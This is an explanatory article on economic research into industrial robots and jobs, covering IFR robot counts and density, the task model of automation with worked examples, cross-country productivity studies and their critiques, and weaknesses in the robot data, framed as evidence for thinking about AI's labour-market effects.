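# What a Decade of Industrial Robot Studies Can and Cannot Predict About AI and Jobs

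## What industrial robots are and why they are used to think about AI

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble, pack and move goods in factories. Since the mid-2010s, economists have tried to measure how their spread affected employment and wages, and the answers differ from country to country. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, new service jobs fully made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced. In France, economists studying similar manufacturing firms reached opposite conclusions about whether automation raises or lowers employment across an industry.

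The dispute now extends beyond manufacturing. Robots are among the best-documented recent cases of machines taking over human tasks, so people who want to know how artificial intelligence will affect jobs often start with them.

### What counts as an industrial robot

The usual definition of an industrial robot, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. It is used for automation in an industrial setting and can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. The manipulator is typically a jointed arm, and an axis is one direction in which it can slide or turn. The robot includes the arm and its motors, the controller that steers it, and the equipment for programming it, but not the gripper or welding torch at the end of the arm. The definition also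 excludes arms that a person steers from a distance.

Industrial robots differ from older factory machinery in that they can be reprogrammed. According to IEEE's *Industrial robots*, a machine is a robot if engineers can switch it to a different part or process by changing its software, which excludes a transfer machine built for a single purpose. The 2017 working-paper version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* lists textile looms, elevators, cranes, conveyor belts and coffee makers among the machines that are not robots. It also lists some that are more like robots, including the storage and retrieval systems of automated warehouses and the equipment that assembles circuit boards. Each of these does only one job, so they are not counted by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body whose statistics nearly all the research relies on. A factory that replaces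 ten packers with ten robot arms therefore adds ten robots to the statistics, but it adds none if it installs a purpose-built packing line instead.

The definition also excludes software and service robots. IFR counts service robots, such as machines that carry goods around a hospital, separately. According to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025.

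Economists sometimes call industrial robots "fully autonomous", meaning only that they run without an operator. The term can mislead readers who have AI in mind, because a person must first teach or program the robot's movement. A conventional robot then repeats that movement, making the same weld on the same spot of each car body, for example. People also design the product, lay out the production cell and repair the robot. Robots mostly take over routine manual work such as welding, assembly, machining, and loading and moving materials. Firms buy them partly to save on wages, but IFR's *Industrial robots* also lists other reasons, including better and more consistent quality, faster production, less scrap and greater safety.

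Some newer robots do not fit this description. "Cobots", designed to share a workspace with people, made up about a tenth of the industrial robots installed in 2022, and some arms now use machine vision to handle parts that are not always in the same place. But most of the employment studies cover years before either was common.

### How many there are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the September 2026 summary of its yearly World Robotics report. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 in China, or 59 percent. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. IFR expects 655,000 installations in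 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote their working paper, the world had between 1.5 and 1.75 million industrial robots, and they cited a forecast of 4 to 6 million by 2025. The forecast was correct, but much of the recent growth took place in China, while the best-known studies examine American and European regions.

Robots are also unevenly spread across industries. In the data behind the 2017 working paper, carmakers had 39 percent of all robots and electronics makers had 19 percent. Metal products had 9 percent, as did plastics and chemicals. Cars and electronics still lead, but in China electronics comes first. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports 96,400 installations in electrical and electronics plants in 2025, 78,900 in car plants and 78,700 in metal and machinery. This clustering makes regional studies possible, because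 a town that builds cars has many more robots than a town that sells insurance.

Researchers compare places of different size by dividing the number of robots by the number of workers, using one of two units. The employment studies mostly use robots per thousand workers of all kinds. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers and Western Europe added 1.6. Germany was far ahead, with 7.6 per thousand in the mid-2010s, according to Dauth and colleagues' figure quoted in Equitable Growth's *The rise of robots in the German labour market*. From 2000 to 2017, the ratio doubled in Germany and quadrupled in Europe as a whole, according to *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022).

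IFR's own measure, robot density, divides the number of robots by manufacturing employees only, so its numbers are much higher. The table gives the density for 2025, converted from IFR's usual "per 10,000". The figures come from reports in two trade publications, Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

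| Country or region | Robots per thousand manufacturing employees, 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 106.6 |
| Singapore | 87.3 |
| Germany | 46.9 |
| Japan | 45.2 |
| Sweden | 39.2 |
| United States | 32.3 |
| European Union | 24.0 |
| China | 19.3 |
| World | 15.2 |

China's robot density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, against about 35 percent in the European Union and 24 percent in North America. The American figure of 32.3 robots per thousand counts only manufacturing employees, who make up fewer than one in ten American workers, so it comes to roughly three robots per thousand workers overall. Comparing 32.3 directly with the "one robot per thousand workers" of the employment studies would wrongly suggest that robots have multiplied thirtyfold. At the 2025 pace of installation, with about 160 million people at work, the United States adds about a quarter of a robot per thousand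 workers each year, before subtracting the robots that firms scrap. The shock that the studies describe as "one more robot per thousand workers" therefore equals several years of American robot purchases.

Reported robot density can also change without any change in factories. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave a world average of 162 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023. Its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave 132 for 2024, because the federation had switched to revised figures for Chinese employment.

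### What the studies measure

The most common outcome is the employment-to-population ratio, which is the number of people in work divided by the population, usually of working age. Economists like it because it counts people who have given up looking for a job, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. Changes in the ratio are measured in percentage points, which are easy to underrate. In a town of 100,000 adults, 60,000 of whom work, one more robot per thousand workers means 60 more robots. If the ratio then falls by 0.2 percentage points, 200 fewer people are in work, or about 3.3 for each robot. Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* reports that same figure for the United States as a whole, citing Acemoglu and Restrepo's article.

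Counting workers misses part of the adjustment, so some researchers look at hours. If a plant cuts everyone from 40 hours a week to 36, employment doesn't change, but the plant uses 10% less labor.

Changes in average wages can be misleading because they depend partly on who is still employed. When a plant lays off its lowest-paid packers, the average wage of the remaining workers rises even though nobody has had a raise. A study of average wages in a region has to correct for this, while a study that follows the same people over time largely avoids the problem.

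Another measure is the labor share, the part of value added that goes to workers. Value added is what a firm earns from its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Suppose a plant has a value added of $10 million and pays $6 million of it to its workers, a labor share of 60 percent. It installs robots, and value added rises to $12 million and pay to $6.6 million. The workers together earn 10 percent more than before, but the labor share has fallen to 55 percent. The effect of the robots on workers therefore looks different depending on whether it is judged by pay or by the labor share, even though both figures are correct. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues noted in *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), a set of slides on an earlier stage of their German research, that the labor share had fallen in most countries over thirty years and that the causes remained uncertain. That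 is one reason they and others test whether robots contributed.

### Effects on a worker, a firm, a region and a nation

Much of the disagreement about robots comes from comparing results measured at different levels. The same robots can leave a worker's job secure, help a firm grow, reduce employment in a region, and have yet another effect on the country as a whole.

In Germany, robots affected existing workers very differently from regional employment. *German Robots*, an early version of research by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that every robot destroys two manufacturing jobs. The same economists found that people who already worked in manufacturing had more stable employment where robots spread, because many of them took over new tasks in their old plants. The lost jobs were mostly openings that young people entering the labor force would otherwise have filled, so a study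 that followed only existing workers would have missed them.

Comparisons between firms can mislead because firms compete. A manufacturer that buys robots can lower its prices and take orders from rivals that did not, an effect known as business stealing. It may well hire while the rivals lay off workers, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would count the rivals' losses as part of the robots' benefit. Brown mentions a French study by Acemoglu and co-authors in which manufacturers that added robots became more productive and profitable, while employment in their industry fell as robot use increased.

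A regional study covers firms that adopt robots, their local rivals, and the shops and services around them. American researchers usually work with commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people live and work. Dauth and colleagues chose local labor markets for their main analysis because earlier research on computers and trade had shown that much of the adjustment to such shocks happens locally. Welders who lose their jobs look for work nearby and spend less in local stores, and new service employers may hire some of them. The regional total includes all of these effects.

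A regional comparison cannot show effects that are the same in every region. Suppose that robots make goods cheaper, which raises employment by 1 percent everywhere, but also displace workers in car-making regions, which lowers employment there by 3 percent. Employment ends up 2 percent lower in car-making regions and 1 percent higher in the others. The comparison correctly finds a gap of 3 percentage points, but it cannot show whether national employment rose or fell, because the 1 percent gain common to all regions cancels out. Economists call this the missing intercept. To estimate the national effect, they need a model of how regions trade with each other, so the result depends on the model as well as the data. In this step, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate shrinks from about six jobs lost per robot within a commuting zone to 3.3 nationwide.

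### Why robots became the reference case for AI

In the early 2010s, the debate about automation relied on forecasts of what machines might be able to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo list several in their working paper. One put 47 percent of American workers at risk over two decades, and another put 57 percent of jobs at risk in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A third, which allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, put the figure at 9 percent. These figures don't estimate job losses, because a firm may find that a feasible machine costs too much, and other employers may hire the workers it does replace.

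With robots, researchers could measure what had already happened. IFR counts robots under one definition in around 40 countries. The database that comes with its *World Robotics 2026* (2026) covers installations and stocks from 1993 to 2025, and published studies typically use one or two decades of it. It is also fairly clear what a robot replaces, since a welding robot makes welds that a welder used to make. An office computer takes over some of a clerk's tasks and helps with others, and the two are hard to tell apart in statistics.

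Cognitive automation is the use of software for tasks that people do by thinking, reading, writing or talking. Its main form today is generative AI, models that produce text, computer code, images or speech in response to instructions. A company can have a model draft a contract, translate a manual or answer a customer. Its effects are again hard to study. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that the common measures of AI exposure assess whether a model could do a task but leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether and how fast anyone adopts it. There is also no agreed unit of AI to count, so researchers have no equivalent of one more robot per thousand workers.

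The workers also differ. Robots most affected people without college degrees in manual jobs, whereas the exposure measures that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared generally rank well-paid occupations as the most exposed to AI. When robots took over work such as welding and packing, economists saw some hiring stop, and new service jobs appear in some cases but not in others. The question is whether the same processes will operate when software takes over drafting, coding and translating, and if so, how large and how fast the effects will be.

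## How automation can raise or lower employment and wages: the task model

Much of the research on robots, and a growing part of the research on AI, uses the task model. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed it from earlier work on computers and routine jobs. In this model, making a product takes many tasks, and a firm can give each one to workers or machines. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines. This takes work away from some people, but it also lowers costs, so firms sell more and need more of the work that people still do. Employment and wages can therefore rise or fall, and economists use the model to work out when each happens.

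### Tasks, workers and machines

To make a car, a company has to design it, order parts, weld and paint the body, and assemble everything. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of the field, starts from a list of such tasks for each product. A "product" can stand for a single firm or a whole industry. Workers belong to groups with different skills, and each group is better at some tasks than at others. Each machine can do only one task, such as welding or running payroll. The firm gives each task to workers or a machine, whichever costs less.

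The task share of a group of workers, or of machines, is the weight in production of the tasks they perform. When the relative costs of tasks change, firms can also do more of one and less of another, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how readily they do so. If the elasticity is zero, firms must combine tasks in fixed proportions. For example, a car needs four wheels however expensive it becomes to mount them. Economists who use the model usually assume a value below one, which means that tasks mostly complement each other.

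Automation begins when an invention lets a machine do a task that previously only workers could do. Firms switch to the machine if it is cheaper than the worker. The share of a group's tasks that the technology displaces determines the displacement effect, which is the fall in demand for the workers who used to do those tasks. The productivity effect, the rise in demand for labor as costs fall and output grows, depends on both that share and the cost saving on each displaced task.

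A machine that is 5 percent cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as one that is 80 percent cheaper, but it saves customers almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation. It occurs when workers were already good at the task, or when the machine is just good enough to be cheaper than they are. In the model, workers are worse off when a mediocre machine takes over a task than when an excellent one does.

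### What happens at a firm that automates

In the model, the labor share of a firm that automates always falls. Suppose a plant spends $100 on each unit it makes, $60 on workers and $40 on machines. It then buys a robot that does $6 worth of the workers' tasks for $3. A unit now costs $97, of which workers receive $54, so the labor share drops from 60 percent to just under 56 percent. If the robot were free, workers would receive $54 out of $94, or about 57 percent, still less than before. Restrepo derives the same result for any degree of substitution between tasks. He finds it harder to determine whether the national labor share rises or falls, because automation also changes wages and moves sales between firms that rely on labor to different degrees.

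Employment at the firm can go either way. Compared with similar firms that did not automate, it changes by roughly this amount:

*change in employment = (demand elasticity − substitution between tasks) × productivity gain − share of tasks displaced*

*productivity gain = labor share × share of tasks displaced × cost saving per task*

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one percent. The productivity gain equals the percentage fall in unit cost, and in this model the firm lowers its price by the same percentage.

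For example, a firm with a labor share of 0.6 might automate 10 percent of its workers' tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 30 percent. Assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand for the firm's product is 4. The productivity gain is 0.6 × 10% × 30%, or 1.8 percent. The firm cuts its price by that amount and sells 7.2 percent more units, which alone would raise employment by the same percentage. The automated tasks are now cheaper relative to the rest, so the firm shifts slightly toward them, which subtracts 0.9 points. The loss of 10 percent of workers' tasks subtracts another 10 points, so employment falls by 3.7 percent overall.

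The table compares this case with two others, in which the machine saves twice as much. The labor share starts at 60 percent in all three cases.

| Cost saving per task | Demand elasticity | Productivity gain | Change in sales revenue | Labor share afterwards | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 1.8% | +5.4% | 54.5% | −3.7% |
| 60% | 4 | 3.6% | +10.8% | 55.1% | +2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 3.6% | −0.7% | 55.1% | −8.9% |

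With the larger saving, the firm grows enough to employ more people, even though workers do fewer of the tasks. But with a demand elasticity of 0.8, the same machine reduces employment by almost 9 percent. An elasticity below one applies to a whole industry rather than a single firm. A furniture maker that cuts its prices can win customers from competitors, but if all furniture makers cut prices together, households may buy only a little more furniture.

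The share of tasks a firm automates affects the size of the employment change but not its direction, because that share appears in both parts of the equation. With an elasticity of 4 and the other figures above, employment rises once the saving per task passes about 48 percent, whether the firm automates 2 percent of tasks or 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, employment would fall even if the machine cost nothing.

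The cost saving in these formulas is close to a difference in logarithms, so large values overstate the ordinary percentage saving. A "60 percent" saving means the machine does the tasks at about half the cost of workers.

Restrepo also works backwards from changes at firms to the technology that must have caused them. European manufacturers that adopted robots typically increased their sales by about 20 percent, while their labor share fell by 10 percent. He assumes that robots replace workers without a college degree, that these workers receive 70 percent of wages, that labor makes up a quarter of all costs, and that the demand elasticity is 10. Under these assumptions, the robots must have taken over 16.8 percent of these workers' tasks and reduced the cost of those tasks by 70 percent. By this estimate, industrial robots are much better than so-so technologies. But the estimate depends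 heavily on the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 5, the implied saving would be about twice as large.

### Why growth at adopting firms says little about the nation

The employment equation gives the difference between a firm that automates and one that doesn't. It can be positive while both are shrinking.

Suppose an industry has 2,000 workers, half at firms that automate and half at rivals that do not. The adopters save 60 percent per task, as in the second row of the table. Each firm faces a demand elasticity of 4, while the elasticity for the industry as a whole is only 0.8. Adopters cut their prices by 3.6 percent, which lowers the industry's average price by 1.8 percent. They sell 8.6 percent more units, mostly by taking sales from rivals, which sell 5.8 percent fewer. With wages unchanged, employment falls to about 968 at the adopters, because machines have taken a tenth of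 the tasks, and to about 942 at the rivals.

Employment fell at both adopters and their rivals, and the industry lost about 90 jobs. An economist who compared the two groups would still find that employment at adopters grew by 2.6 percent relative to their rivals.

The national effect can also differ from the loss in this industry, because the industry's customers pay less and can spend the difference elsewhere, and other employers may hire the people who leave. Restrepo calls this movement of economic activity toward other firms and industries a change in product mix. The growing firms may need different workers. If spending shifts from factory goods to business services, for example, demand rises for people with the skills service firms want. If the growing and shrinking firms employ the same kinds of workers in the same proportions, the shift does not change total demand for any group.

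For this reason Restrepo thinks economists give demand elasticities too much weight when they discuss the whole economy. A high elasticity means that a lot of business moves between firms or industries, which can be good or bad for workers overall. The national result depends on the size of the productivity effect relative to the displacement effect, and on how easily displaced workers can take up other tasks. A comparison between firms captures neither, because the productivity effect that all firms share is part of the missing intercept, and a worker who moves from a factory to a hospital drops out of the manufacturing data.

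### When real wages fall

In the model, automation raises the average real wage across the economy. A firm uses a machine only if it is cheaper than the worker, so every adoption lowers costs, and competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers. The price of machines stays the same regardless of demand, so machine owners cannot capture the gain. Workers receive it instead, because the average wage buys more.

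Particular groups of workers can still lose. The wage equation in Restrepo's review combines the productivity effect, which helps everyone, with the change in product mix and the displacement effect on each group. The result also depends on how easily workers can move to other tasks. Displaced workers compete for those tasks with the people who already do them, which softens their own loss and spreads part of it to others. Employment moves in the same direction as wages, because in the model fewer people in a group work when its pay falls.

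An example shows how mobility affects wages. Suppose one group earns a third of all wages, and machines take over a tenth of its tasks at a saving of 30 percent. Average real wages rise by 1 percent (a third of 10 percent, times 30 percent). If the displaced workers can find enough other tasks only when the group's pay falls by 3 percent relative to everyone else's, the group's real wages fall by 1 percent and other workers' wages rise by 2 percent. If moving were easier and the relative cut were only 0.6 percent, the group would gain 0.6 percent and the others 1.2 percent. If moving were as hard as in the first case but the machines saved three times as much, average wages would rise by 3 percent, with the group gaining 1 percent and the others 4 percent.

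In each case the displaced group does worse than other workers, but its real wages fall only when the cost saving is small and moving is difficult. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) add in *Tasks at work*, the fullest statement of the model so far, that the displacement must also be concentrated on particular groups. If machines took the same share of tasks from every group, all workers would share equally in the losses and gains, so everyone's wage would rise with the average.

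Automation can also hurt workers whose own tasks are not automated. When machines take over middle-paid office or factory work, the people who did it may apply for jobs in shops and warehouses and push down wages there. An estimate that compares workers exposed to automation with those they closely compete with for jobs would then understate the harm, because both groups have lost.

### New tasks and better machines

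Automation alone would give machines a growing share of tasks and keep lowering the labor share. For long periods of history the labor share did not keep falling, and Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this by arguing that technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Advances in X-ray and other imaging equipment made radiology an occupation, and computers did the same for programming. *Tasks at work*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, also lists management consulting, design, and smartphone-based delivery jobs.

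In the model, new tasks are the reverse of automation. They give workers more to do and raise output, which increases the labor share and the wages of the groups that get them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. Using industry data, they attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. New work is still common. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced after 1970, and new work tends to pay more because few people have the expertise for it.

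Acemoglu and colleagues show that tools that make workers better at their current tasks need not benefit those workers, even though such tools are often called "augmenting". If a better drill lets a crew drill twice as fast, but builders want only a few more holes, the price of drilling falls by more than the crew's output rises, and most of the benefit goes to other people. New tasks avoid this problem because workers can spread their time over more kinds of work instead of producing more of the same.

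Machines can also get better at tasks that people no longer do. A factory might replace its steam engine with an electric motor, or an old welding robot with a faster one. Economists call this progress at the intensive margin, whereas automation, which moves a task from a worker to a machine for the first time, takes place at the extensive margin. If the firm in the table's second row had gotten its 3.6 percent productivity gain from better versions of machines it already had, no worker would have lost a task, and employment would have risen by 12.6 percent instead of 2.6 percent. When tasks complement each other, such improvements also raise the labor share.

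Both kinds of progress can look the same in a firm's accounts. A plant that buys ten robots might be replacing its welders or its worn-out robots. A study that counts investment in machinery mixes the two, and Restrepo thinks this explains part of the disagreement over French firms. The distinction also implies that the first robots in an industry may harm employment more than later ones, since later purchases include more upgrades.

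### Assumptions that economists dispute

The version of the model above assumes competitive labor markets, in which workers earn only what they could earn elsewhere. Many workers earn more than that because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays well to keep staff motivated. Economists call the excess a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the model and finds that firms target automation at jobs that pay rents, because automating those jobs saves the most money.

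Suppose a factory worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the work for $24 an hour saves the firm $3. But the economy spends $24 on the machine to free a worker whose time is worth $20 in another job, so it loses $4 an hour. This cannot happen in the competitive version of the model, where a machine that is cheaper for the firm is also cheaper for society.

The 35 percent rent in this example is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the average job that automation displaced in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They calculate that cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 percent over that period, but that the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that share to lost rents. If they are right,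 average wages may rise less than the competitive model implies, and displaced workers lose more.

Employers can also have power over wages. A company that is the main employer in a town may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, which makes hiring expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this also leads firms to hire too few people and automate too much.

Another disputed assumption is that a machine can replace a worker perfectly within a task. Restrepo defends it for narrow tasks, arguing that a welding robot makes the same weld as a welder and that maintaining the robot is a separate task that people still do. He accepts that the assumption fits less well where customers prefer to deal with a human, and that some machines need an operator. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo argue that the conclusions hold as long as these operators account for a small part of the cost.

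A related objection is that tasks may be linked, whereas the standard model lets a firm decide about each one separately. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product, as the failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker who divides the day equally among four tasks and hands one to a machine can give each of the other three a third more time. The worker does them better, and because the qualities multiply, each improvement is worth more if the machine also does its part well. Labor income can then rise even though workers perform fewer tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures that add up the tasks a machine could do will overstate displacement.

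It may also matter which tasks disappear from a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that where automation removed the simpler tasks of an occupation, wages rose and employment fell, because fewer people were qualified for what was left. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. For example, MIT Sloan reports that as computers took over inventory clerks' most specialized tasks, the number of clerks more than doubled and their real wages fell by 13 percent. In the basic task model, the wages and employment of a group that loses tasks move in the same direction, so a single "share of tasks displaced" cannot capture these opposite movements.

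The result that average wages rise also depends on an elastic supply of capital, meaning that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant price. Restrepo treats this as true in the long run, when savers have had time to finance new machines and interest rates have returned to normal. In the short run, machines or the money to buy them may be scarce, which raises their price and gives their owners part of the gain that would otherwise have gone to wages.

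The model's equations are approximations that are reasonable when a technology takes over a few percent of tasks, as robots did in most countries, but become less reliable as the share grows. The model also assumes that every group of workers keeps some tasks that neither machines nor other groups can do, which rules out an economy where AI does nearly all the work.

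## Comparing industries across countries, and the robot counts behind the studies

In the task model, whether robots help or hurt workers depends largely on how much they lower costs. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, were the first to look for these savings across many countries. They tested whether industries that added more robots also became more productive, using data from the United States, South Korea, Australia and 14 European countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. Robots also raised total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, and lowered the prices of the industries' products. Total employment did not fall significantly, but the share of low-skilled workers in it fell significantly.

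Labor productivity in these countries grew by about 2 percent a year, so robots would account for almost a fifth of the growth. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015), an earlier version of the same study, compared the effect with that of steam power. Steam added about 0.35 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, but it did so for 60 years, while the robot estimate covers 14.

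### Predicting which industries would buy robots

Each observation in the data is one industry in one country, such as German car making or Danish food processing. Nine of the 14 industries are in manufacturing. The others are agriculture, mining, construction, utilities, and education and research. Across these industries, the average country had 0.58 robots per million hours worked in 1993 and 1.48 in 2007. (A million hours is a year's work for roughly 600 people.) Over that period, makers of transport equipment added 8.1 robots per million hours, while the increase was no more than about 0.02 in half of all observations.

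The data are so uneven that a few car industries could determine the result, so Graetz and Michaels ranked the observations by robot growth and used the rank instead of the number of robots. In the 2015 version of their paper, productivity grew 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year faster at the top of this ranking than at the bottom.

This correlation could arise because successful industries have the money to buy robots. To address this, Graetz and Michaels looked for a predictor of robot purchases that dated from before robots were common. They took the list of jobs that robots do, such as welding and assembling, and marked every occupation in the US census whose title contained one of them. An industry's "replaceability" is the fraction of its American working hours in 1980 that came from those occupations. When robot prices fell, industries with high replaceability added the most robots.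 Graetz and Michaels then related productivity growth only to the part of robot growth that replaceability predicts. A predictor used this way is called an instrument. The 2018 article added a second instrument, the share of an industry's tasks in 1980 that involved reaching for and handling objects, because robot arms typically do this work.

Both instruments rest on the assumption that industries with this kind of work had no other reason for their productivity to grow unusually fast or slowly after 1993. This is a strong assumption because factories full of welders and assemblers in 1980 later faced import competition and reorganized production in many ways, and any effect of these changes on productivity would be counted as an effect of robots. Graetz and Michaels adjusted for investment in computers and other capital, which removes only some of these influences.

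### Comparing car plants with schools

Suppose robots have no effect on productivity. Output per hour still grows by 3 percent a year in car making and metal products, because of better management and other machinery, but by only half a percent in education and construction. Car plants add eight robots per million hours, metal plants add two, and schools and building sites add none. Across the four industries, more robots go with faster productivity growth, so a regression would give a positive estimate for the effect of robots. The relation disappears when the comparison is limited to car making and metal products, the only two industries that added robots. Adding more countries doesn't fix this, because every country has both kinds of industry.

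In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) used Graetz and Michaels' own code to show that their results have this problem. Manufacturing industries had added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours, compared with 0.084 in the other industries. Ranking the observations made the problem worse by exaggerating tiny differences. The median observation added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than the one at the 5th percentile, while the one at the 95th percentile added 7.823 more than the median, yet both gaps are the same size in the ranking.

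Bekhtiar and colleagues then compared manufacturing industries only with each other. The table gives their estimates of the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking over the 14 years. These estimates use replaceability as the instrument and adjust for the age of each industry's workers.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Nine manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (log change) | +1.203 | +0.616 |
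| Total factor productivity (log change) | +0.909 | +0.668 |
| Output prices (log change) | −0.876 | −0.411, not significant |
| Hourly wages (log change) | +0.088 | −0.022, weakly significant |
| Low-skilled share of hours (percentage points) | −13.7 | +0.3, not significant |

The estimate of 1.203 means that output per hour more than tripled at the top of the ranking relative to the bottom, which is hard to believe. Within manufacturing, the gain is 85 percent, the wage effect goes from a gain of about 9 percent to a loss of about 2 percent, and the fall in low-skilled work disappears. In some other estimates, the middle-skilled share of hours fell instead, but this result did not hold up with the instrument.

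The halved productivity effect is also uncertain. Without the adjustment for age, it was 0.210, with a margin of error that included both zero and the estimate for all industries. Bekhtiar and colleagues had a good reason to adjust for age, since a shortage of middle-aged workers may encourage firms to automate and affect productivity directly. But an estimate that triples after a few extra controls could easily change again with others, and they acknowledge that some bias probably remains. The instrument also has one value per industry, so the manufacturing results depend on nine values.

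Graetz and Michaels' headline figure is less affected than the table suggests, because they calculated it from a more cautious estimate instead of the instrument. That estimate compares the same industry across countries, for example German with Spanish car making, which removes the fixed difference between factories and schools. They found that productivity in the whole economy would have been 5 percent lower in 2007 if robot use had not grown since 1993. Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing and got 2 percent, or 4 percent with their preferred estimate of 0.616. Robots would then have added between 0.14 and 0.29 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.36 in Graetz and Michaels' calculation.

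The second instrument does worse. Across all industries, those with more reaching and handling in 1980 added more robots, as expected, but within manufacturing they added fewer. An instrument has to affect robot use in the same direction everywhere, and this one appears to work only because schools and building sites have both few robots and little reaching and handling. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using it with these data.

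They also looked at 2008 to 2015 and found no clear effect on productivity, prices or wages in manufacturing. They suggest that robots may already have had their main impact by 2008, but the evidence is thin because the later data lacked the information on workers' ages that had made the productivity effect visible in the earlier period. The later years also include the financial crisis and the recovery, which Graetz and Michaels had deliberately avoided by stopping in 2007.

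### Where the robot counts come from

Both teams depend on IFR's data, as do Acemoglu and Restrepo in their study of American regions. IFR asks nearly all robot suppliers how many robots they installed in each country, broken down by the customer's industry and, separately, by what the robots do. National robot associations supply data on the companies that do not answer. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, note that IFR collects these figures mainly to inform its members about their market, so the data cover car and electronics makers in much more detail than other customers. They still consider the data the only reliable source that covers many countries and industries over a long period.

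Many robots are missing from the industry figures. Between 1993 and 2019, the average country had 45 percent of its robots assigned to no industry, according to Jurkat and colleagues. In Western and Northern Europe the share was 28 percent, and it has fallen sharply everywhere since 2005. Sometimes robots go unassigned because the supplier does not know the customer's industry. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that IFR also withholds figures to protect its members' business secrets. If fewer than four companies contribute to a number, IFR moves the robots to an "unspecified" class and prints a zero for the industry. This rule applies to installations since 2014, so it mostly affects recent studies, especially those of small countries. A researcher who takes the zeros literally will count some industries that bought robots as having bought none.

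The early years have larger gaps. Only eight European countries have industry figures for the whole period since 1993. Graetz and Michaels filled in the early figures for about half of their countries by assuming that each industry's share of new robots was the same as in later years. If food makers started late, this method gives them robots in the 1990s that they did not have and understates the later growth in their robot use. The productivity results were similar when the economists left these countries out. But random errors in robot counts usually push estimates toward zero, so they are a bigger problem for findings of no effect, such as those for total hours and for 2008 to 2015.

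The coverage of some national series also changed. Before 2011, the figures for the United States included Canada and Mexico, so a welding robot in a Mexican car plant was counted as American. This inflates the robot totals behind estimates of American jobs lost per robot. Japan's figures included single-purpose machines until 2000, and Graetz and Michaels left Japan out because of this change. They also had to leave out China because it lacked output data, so their averages don't cover two of the largest robot users.

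Dividing robots by workers creates another problem. The IFR counts a robot that makes rubber parts for cars under the car industry, while the standard industrial classification puts the workers who make those parts under rubber and plastics. Unless researchers correct for this, the number of robots per worker looks too high in car making and too low in rubber and plastics.

Nobody counts the robots still in use, so outside Japan the IFR estimates the number by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot is scrapped at that age. Müller cites a study from 2000 that put the average life closer to 15 years, but expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five. An error in the assumed lifespan changes the estimated number of robots in use, and therefore any estimate of the effect per robot, but it matters less for the ranking of industries. Graetz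 and Michaels assumed instead that 10 percent of robots wear out each year, and got similar results with 5 or 15 percent.

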